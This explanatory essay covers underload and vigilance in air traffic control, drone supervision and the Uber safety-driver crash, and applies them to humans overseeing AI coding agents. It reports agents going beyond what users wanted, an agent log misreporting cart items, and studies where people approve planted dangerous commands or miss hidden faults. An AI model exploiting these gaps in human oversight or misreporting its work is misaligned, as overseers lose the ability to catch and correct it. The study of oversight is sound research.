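Four controllers tested CODA in a simulator in Madrid in March 2025. The software either proposed flights for an AI assistant to manage or assigned them automatically, and the controllers could take flights back. In one scenario, traffic gradually fell, as it does after a rush. Bonelli reports better vigilance and situational awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times.

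Mental workload didn't change significantly, partly because the controllers had to monitor the flights that the assistant was managing. The project's website, CODA, nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. The trial involved only four controllers, so all of these results are only a first indication. The software also predicted vigilance less accurately than workload or fatigue, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect lapses in a controller's attention.

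Veyrié and colleagues asked controllers what would make such a system acceptable. They held three workshops with eight expert instructors in all, though only two attended the last. Those two thought the planned five seconds for a veto were "much too short" and preferred 10 or 15. They also wanted about five minutes' warning of a change, and a mark on the radar screen beside anything the software had altered. A system they had to check constantly would take up their time, and one that did too much routine work would erode their skills.

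The controllers also wanted little information about their own mental state, preferably only a fatigue warning. They suggested that the system could alert a supervisor too. Other controllers may like that less, because a sensor that reported drowsiness would be a more personal version of the "snitch patch".

Confusion about who holds a task is more dangerous when the software returns work than when it takes it. A controller who doesn't notice the software taking a task may duplicate its work, but if the controller doesn't notice a task being returned, nobody does it. A controller whose attention has drifted is the most likely to miss the notice. The software should therefore keep the task until the controller accepts it, just as a sector keeps responsibility for an aircraft until the next sector accepts it.

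CODA's display shows who is handling each flight by moving it between the controller's column and the assistant's. A controller may delay an instruction on purpose, for example to keep options open for the order of arrivals, and the software can't always detect the reason for the delay. Veyrié and colleagues therefore let the controller reject or reclaim even tasks that would normally be eligible.

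Other European projects focus on helping controllers. Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, propose an assistant for Swedish airspace that would do some tasks on its own and keep the controller informed. Sweden expects more traffic and a shortage of staff, so the pressure there is to reduce controllers' workload. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a test in which eight experienced controllers resolved conflicts with and without AI advice. The project had not yet released results.

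### What is there to return in a quiet sector?

Adaptive automation can only hand back work that automation has taken over. In Di Flumeri's experiment, automation had taken over most of the controller's job. But in an ordinary en route sector today, a controller with three aircraft already accepts them, talks to the pilots and makes the decisions, so lowering the level of automation would add almost no work.

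The exception is the search for conflicts, which controllers now share with conflict alert and conflict probes. A supervisor could switch these tools off on quiet nights to make the controller search, but this would usually do more harm than good. Suppose again that the alert prevents 95 per cent of the losses of separation that would otherwise occur, and that a fully attentive controller resolves 98 of every 100 conflicts early. Without the alert, the other two become losses of separation. With the alert on, two losses would occur if the controller left 40 conflicts to the software. So switching off the alert helps only if the controller would otherwise leave more than 40 per cent of conflicts to it and regains full attention without it.

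A better arrangement would have controllers search for conflicts themselves before they see the longer-range predictions, and would keep the alert as a backup. No experiment described here tested this arrangement.

### Simpler remedies

Closing positions is the only remedy for light loads that control rooms use routinely. It needs no sensors, but the extra work it creates can draw attention away from the traffic, as at Überlingen, and it can't help once every sector is merged. SafeTeam argues that predicting 30 to 60 minutes ahead how aircraft will interact would help supervisors manage workload, because a sector with few aircraft can still be complex if their routes conflict.

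Designers can also leave the decision with the controller at all times, which avoids the transitions and the confusion over ownership. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students who kept the decision were also quicker to fix conflicts that the software had missed. This is a sound rule for new tools, but it doesn't relieve underload in a sector where there are no decisions to make.

Giving controllers an extra task might keep them engaged when traffic is light. In 2012 Pop and colleagues trained 16 undergraduates for six weeks on an air traffic simulator. Over the next four weeks, the students monitored lanes of traffic for failures of the technology that kept aircraft apart, using either a more or a less engaging version of the task. Their performance declined during the sessions in every condition except the more engaging version after extended practice. Working controllers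 have far more practice than the students did, so they might benefit sooner, but the experiment didn't test them.

An extra task may help even if it is separate from the main one. Carretta and French (2012) describe earlier experiments by St. John and Risser in which a simple mental task appeared to reduce the decline in vigilance among people watching for targets. The task worked better when it started as physiological signals showed attention slipping.

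Work invented to keep controllers awake competes with their job for attention. The Lexington controller, for example, was counting strips when the jet took off. An added task is safer if it makes the controller look at the traffic, so asking which two aircraft will pass closest in the next ten minutes would be safer than setting a puzzle on another screen. Controllers may still come to resent questions whose answers nobody needs, and experiments lasting a few weeks can't show whether controllers would take such questions seriously for years.

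Shorter stints are the other obvious choice, since regular rests prevented the decline in Mackworth's experiments. However, they require more handovers. Two controllers covering six hours hand over five times in one-hour stints and 11 times in half-hour stints. Judging by Bailey's records, the extra handovers may do little harm, but shorter stints may also do little good in ordinary traffic.

The case for short stints is stronger on a very quiet night, when the work most resembles Mackworth's clock test. A break also allows a nap, and naps improved vigilance in simulated night shifts. But short stints require a second qualified controller close enough to take over, which a tower with one person on duty doesn't have.

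## Are lightly loaded supervisors of AI agents safer?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as editing files, running programs or ordering goods. One person can supervise several agents at once, approving only a few of their steps. An employer worried about missed errors might give each supervisor fewer agents to watch. That helps only if people with less to watch don't miss a larger share of the errors.

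### What the supervisor does

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers oversee AI agents in at least four ways. They set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch while it runs and review the result. Some also take shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

Many of these supervisors are not lightly loaded. A survey of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But some agents now work alone for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of the stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, however, nearly doubled in three months, to more than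 45 minutes.

The number of agents is only a rough guide to a supervisor's workload, just as the number of aircraft is only a rough guide to a controller's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by just 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If ten agents each finished 20 tasks a day, that would mean about 78 reviews a day with the first system and 59 with the second.

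### Missed problems per supervisor and per agent

The number of problems that get past a supervisor is a product of three things:

missed problems = agents × problems per agent × chance of missing each problem

In this invented example, each agent causes one problem every working day, or 20 a month. A supervisor with 30 agents misses 5 per cent of the problems. A supervisor with 10 agents is less attentive and misses 15 per cent.

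| | 30 agents per supervisor | 10 agents per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per supervisor each month | 600 | 200 |
| Chance of missing each problem | 5% | 15% |
| Missed problems per supervisor | 30 | 30 |
| Missed problems per agent | 1 | 3 |
| Missed problems in a company with 30 agents | 30 | 90 |

The two supervisors each miss 30 problems a month, so a manager who compares their records would see no difference. But the company now needs three supervisors for its 30 agents instead of one, and together they miss 90 problems a month instead of 30.

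For a company with a fixed number of agents, the number per supervisor matters only if it changes the number of problems per agent or the share of problems that supervisors miss. Supervisors with fewer agents might plan each task better and so prevent some problems. If this halved the problems per agent, the company would miss 45 a month, still more than 30. If the supervisors instead missed only 2 per cent of the original number of problems, rather than 15 per cent, the company would miss 12.

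### What the controllers' error rates imply

On Murphy and Shapiro's curve, the error rate per pair of aircraft was nearly flat, so controllers with fewer aircraft made fewer errors mainly because there were fewer possible conflicts. Extending this to AI agents is an inference. Most agent errors, such as deleting a file or misreading an instruction, probably involve only one agent. If supervisors were equally likely to miss each problem whatever their load, a supervisor with 10 agents would miss a third as many problems as one with 30. But dividing 30 agents among three supervisors wouldn't reduce the total number the company missed, because the agents would cause just as many problems.

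Agents can also interfere with each other, for example by editing the same file, and in that case the number of pairs matters. Thirty agents form 435 pairs. Dividing them into three groups of ten puts 135 of those pairs within groups, but the other 300 still exist, and the two agents in each of them have different supervisors. A company would gain from the smaller groups only if it also kept their work separate, as sector boundaries partly do for aircraft.

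The inference is weakest for very light loads, because the curve gives little information about sectors with fewer than three aircraft. The inference also assumes that agents fail independently. If 30 agents share a faulty instruction, a supervisor who finds the error once can correct it for all of them, which would be a reason to put them under one person.

To test the inference, researchers would have to measure how a supervisor's chance of missing a problem changes with the number of agents. None of the studies below did that, but several show how likely people are to miss problems when watching one or a few agents.

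### How habits change with experience

At the time, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

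Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every step and watch for moments when they are needed. Another possible explanation is that users who turn approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead, so the same vigilance would produce more interruptions. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. By the company's estimate, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

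These figures don't measure how many problems users missed. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

A user may also step in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents cause fewer problems, but they also give people less reason to look, which may make people more likely to miss each problem. If agents cause half as many problems and supervisors become twice as likely to miss each one, the number of missed problems stays the same.

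### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test of how well people spot a rare fault. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

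Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. This difference suggests that a lighter load would help only a little. The share of testers who missed the problem rose from 83 to 95 per cent, so giving every tester a short session would have prevented only about an eighth of the misses in the long ones. Most testers were already approving too readily when they had seen few requests.

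The testers worked in a practice environment, where a destroyed file would have done them no harm, so developers might take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. But its records of ordinary use also suggest that people often approve by habit. Users accept 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes.

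The contrast with plans might mean that people think harder about a few important questions than about many trivial ones. If so, a light load of well-chosen decisions could work better than a heavy load of routine ones. But a user can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that people find faults in plans.

The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. It let 116 through, and the testers caught six of those. Keeping the testers as a second check would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

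This check lightens the supervisor's load further. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic began making this the default in August 2026. The supervisor sees fewer requests and has to notice without help anything the check misses. In an earlier evaluation, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

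### Hidden faults in finished work

Supervisors also have to judge finished work, where a fault may not be obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the supplied checks detected in two, and had a fault that they didn't detect in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

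Each person had one agent and one task at a time, and could keep testing until satisfied. Participants corrected only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Faults were not rare, since four of the six tasks had one. A supervisor with a single agent can therefore miss most of its hidden errors, although the experiment had no group with several agents for comparison.

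Advanced programmers corrected 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents didn't help. In an earlier set of interviews, one person described checking less after an agent had done well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

People seemed to look harder after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that supervisors quickly lose the habit of checking when their agents rarely fail, because the 11 cases came from only six people. People also caught 39 per cent of hidden faults that came before the visible one, so a warning that wears off can't fully explain why they caught so few after a correct task.

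Better displays may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to run three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. One person believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a clearer interface and tested it with another 12 people. They found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

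*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output, and should supervise while the agent is working. Watching the work would let a supervisor stop a harmful action before it happens. But if the agent is reliable, the supervisor spends most of the time waiting for a rare event, and attention tends to fade during that kind of task.

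### Time to deal with trouble

A supervisor with few agents has more time for each one, and careful supervision takes time. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they corrected a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or finding it may have given them more work.

Suppose each agent finishes four pieces of work a day, one of them faulty. A supervisor who spends 10.8 minutes on the faulty piece and 5.8 minutes on each of the others needs about 28 minutes a day per agent. Ten agents would take 4.7 hours a day and thirty would take 14.1. In an eight-hour day, a supervisor with thirty agents could check only 57 per cent of the work. If the rest went through unread, the supervisor would miss at least 43 per cent of the problems, compared with the 15 per cent assumed earlier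 for the bored supervisor. Real reviews may be quicker, since the times in the experiment cover the whole task, but with enough agents the supervisor would still run out of time.

Spare time also helps when two agents need attention at once. If each agent independently needs its supervisor for about 11 minutes in an eight-hour day, two or more of ten agents will need help at the same moment about 2 per cent of the time. With thirty agents, the figure is about 15 per cent. These overlaps grow faster than the number of agents, much as pairs of aircraft do. Even agents that never interfere with each other need the same person's attention, so the earlier inference left out a benefit of smaller groups.

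How much the delay matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. The company loses some time if the agent stops and asks, but the damage can grow if it carries on. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. One person could supervise more agents if they stopped reliably, but someone would still have to notice the mistakes that the agents don't detect.

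The case for a light load therefore depends on people using their spare time to check the work, and experiments with drones show that only some people do.

### Four drones for four hours

Military drone operators already supervise machines that mostly run themselves. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that shifts can last 12 hours and that operators spend most of that time waiting.

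In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned the routes and tracked targets, while the supervisor chose areas to search, identified targets and approved attacks on hostile ones. Hart worked in Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment.

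The software prompted people to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The required tasks took only 1.87 per cent of people's time on average, but people kept themselves busy for 11.4 per cent of the time, mostly by adding searches and changing plans. All three groups were about equally busy, so the experiment can't show how different loads affect performance. People were completely distracted from the task for 44 per cent of the time, and their full attention to it declined over the first three hours.

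Hart compared the results with an earlier study in which people were busy 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Both the best and the worst scores came from the people with little to do. More than a third of them destroyed all the hostile targets, which nobody in the busier study managed, but five of the 30 destroyed none, while everyone in the busier study destroyed at least one.

The lightly loaded group had the advantage of only two hostile targets to destroy, while the busier group had five. But Hart took the busier group's scores from the condition in which people had done best. The wide spread may come partly from the small number of targets, since missing one of two halves the number destroyed. Still, the result fits the idea that spare time helps people who use it and harms people who stop watching.

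The best performer gave the task her full attention 75 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 34 per cent. The second best did so only 45 per cent of the time, but during a two-hour political argument with another participant, he looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. The third person in the room joined the argument too, but worked on her laptop during the pauses and did much worse. Frequent glances may therefore be enough when targets stay visible for a long time, but they are less likely to catch a problem that lasts only a few seconds.

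Creating extra work had mixed effects. People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but the software tracked targets less well, apparently because their changes interrupted it. Each additional percentage point of time spent busy was associated with a 0.64-point drop in the share of time that the vehicles kept track of targets. A bored supervisor of AI agents could do similar harm by changing the instructions of agents that were working well.

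Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tried to copy the second-best performer's habits. Nine MIT students worked two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that reminded them to look at the screen. The chimes didn't improve their scores, and some students found the chimes confusing because they were already concentrating. The most distracted student did seem to benefit.

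These students were distracted only 12 per cent of the time, although their task was about as undemanding as the one in Hart's experiment. Their higher pay per session or their low scores on a test of how easily people get bored might explain the difference. Supervisors with the same load may therefore differ widely in how likely they are to miss a problem, which an average would not show, so a company that puts ten agents under one person depends heavily on whom it chooses.

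### One car and one safety driver

Supervising a single self-driving car is about as light as a supervisor's load can be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

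The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Transport Topics reported that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds, in which a car going 39 miles an hour, the speed at impact, travels about 286 feet. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

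She had ample spare capacity, but it didn't help because she wasn't watching. A vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation. *Underload on the Road* notes that detection declines mostly during the first 15 minutes of a watch, but she had been looking at her phone from the beginning. Complacency fits better, and the NTSB also described it that way.

Uber's management made the lapse more likely to go unnoticed. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight of operators and its lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that Uber originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in October 2017. A colleague in the next seat could have seen both the road and the phone, unlike a second controller at Lexington, who would have been downstairs at the radar.

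The crash shows that a supervisor can be inattentive even with only one machine to watch. A single crash can't show how often safety drivers look away, or whether a busier driver would have watched more closely.

### How to measure the effect of load

Researchers can study this question more easily with AI agents than with aircraft, because they can plant harmless faults. They could randomly assign supervisors to 1, 10 or 30 agents, keep the number of faults per agent the same, and record what share of the faults each group misses. The sessions would have to last several hours and the faults be as rare as in real work, because short sessions or frequent faults would give people a good reason to keep looking.

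The researchers would need about 140 people in each group to tell a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent, if each person encountered one planted fault. Anthropic's experiment had more than seven times that many people in total. A company could run a smaller version by planting faults in its own agents' work. This would measure its supervisors' miss rate at their usual load, provided they didn't know which faults were planted.
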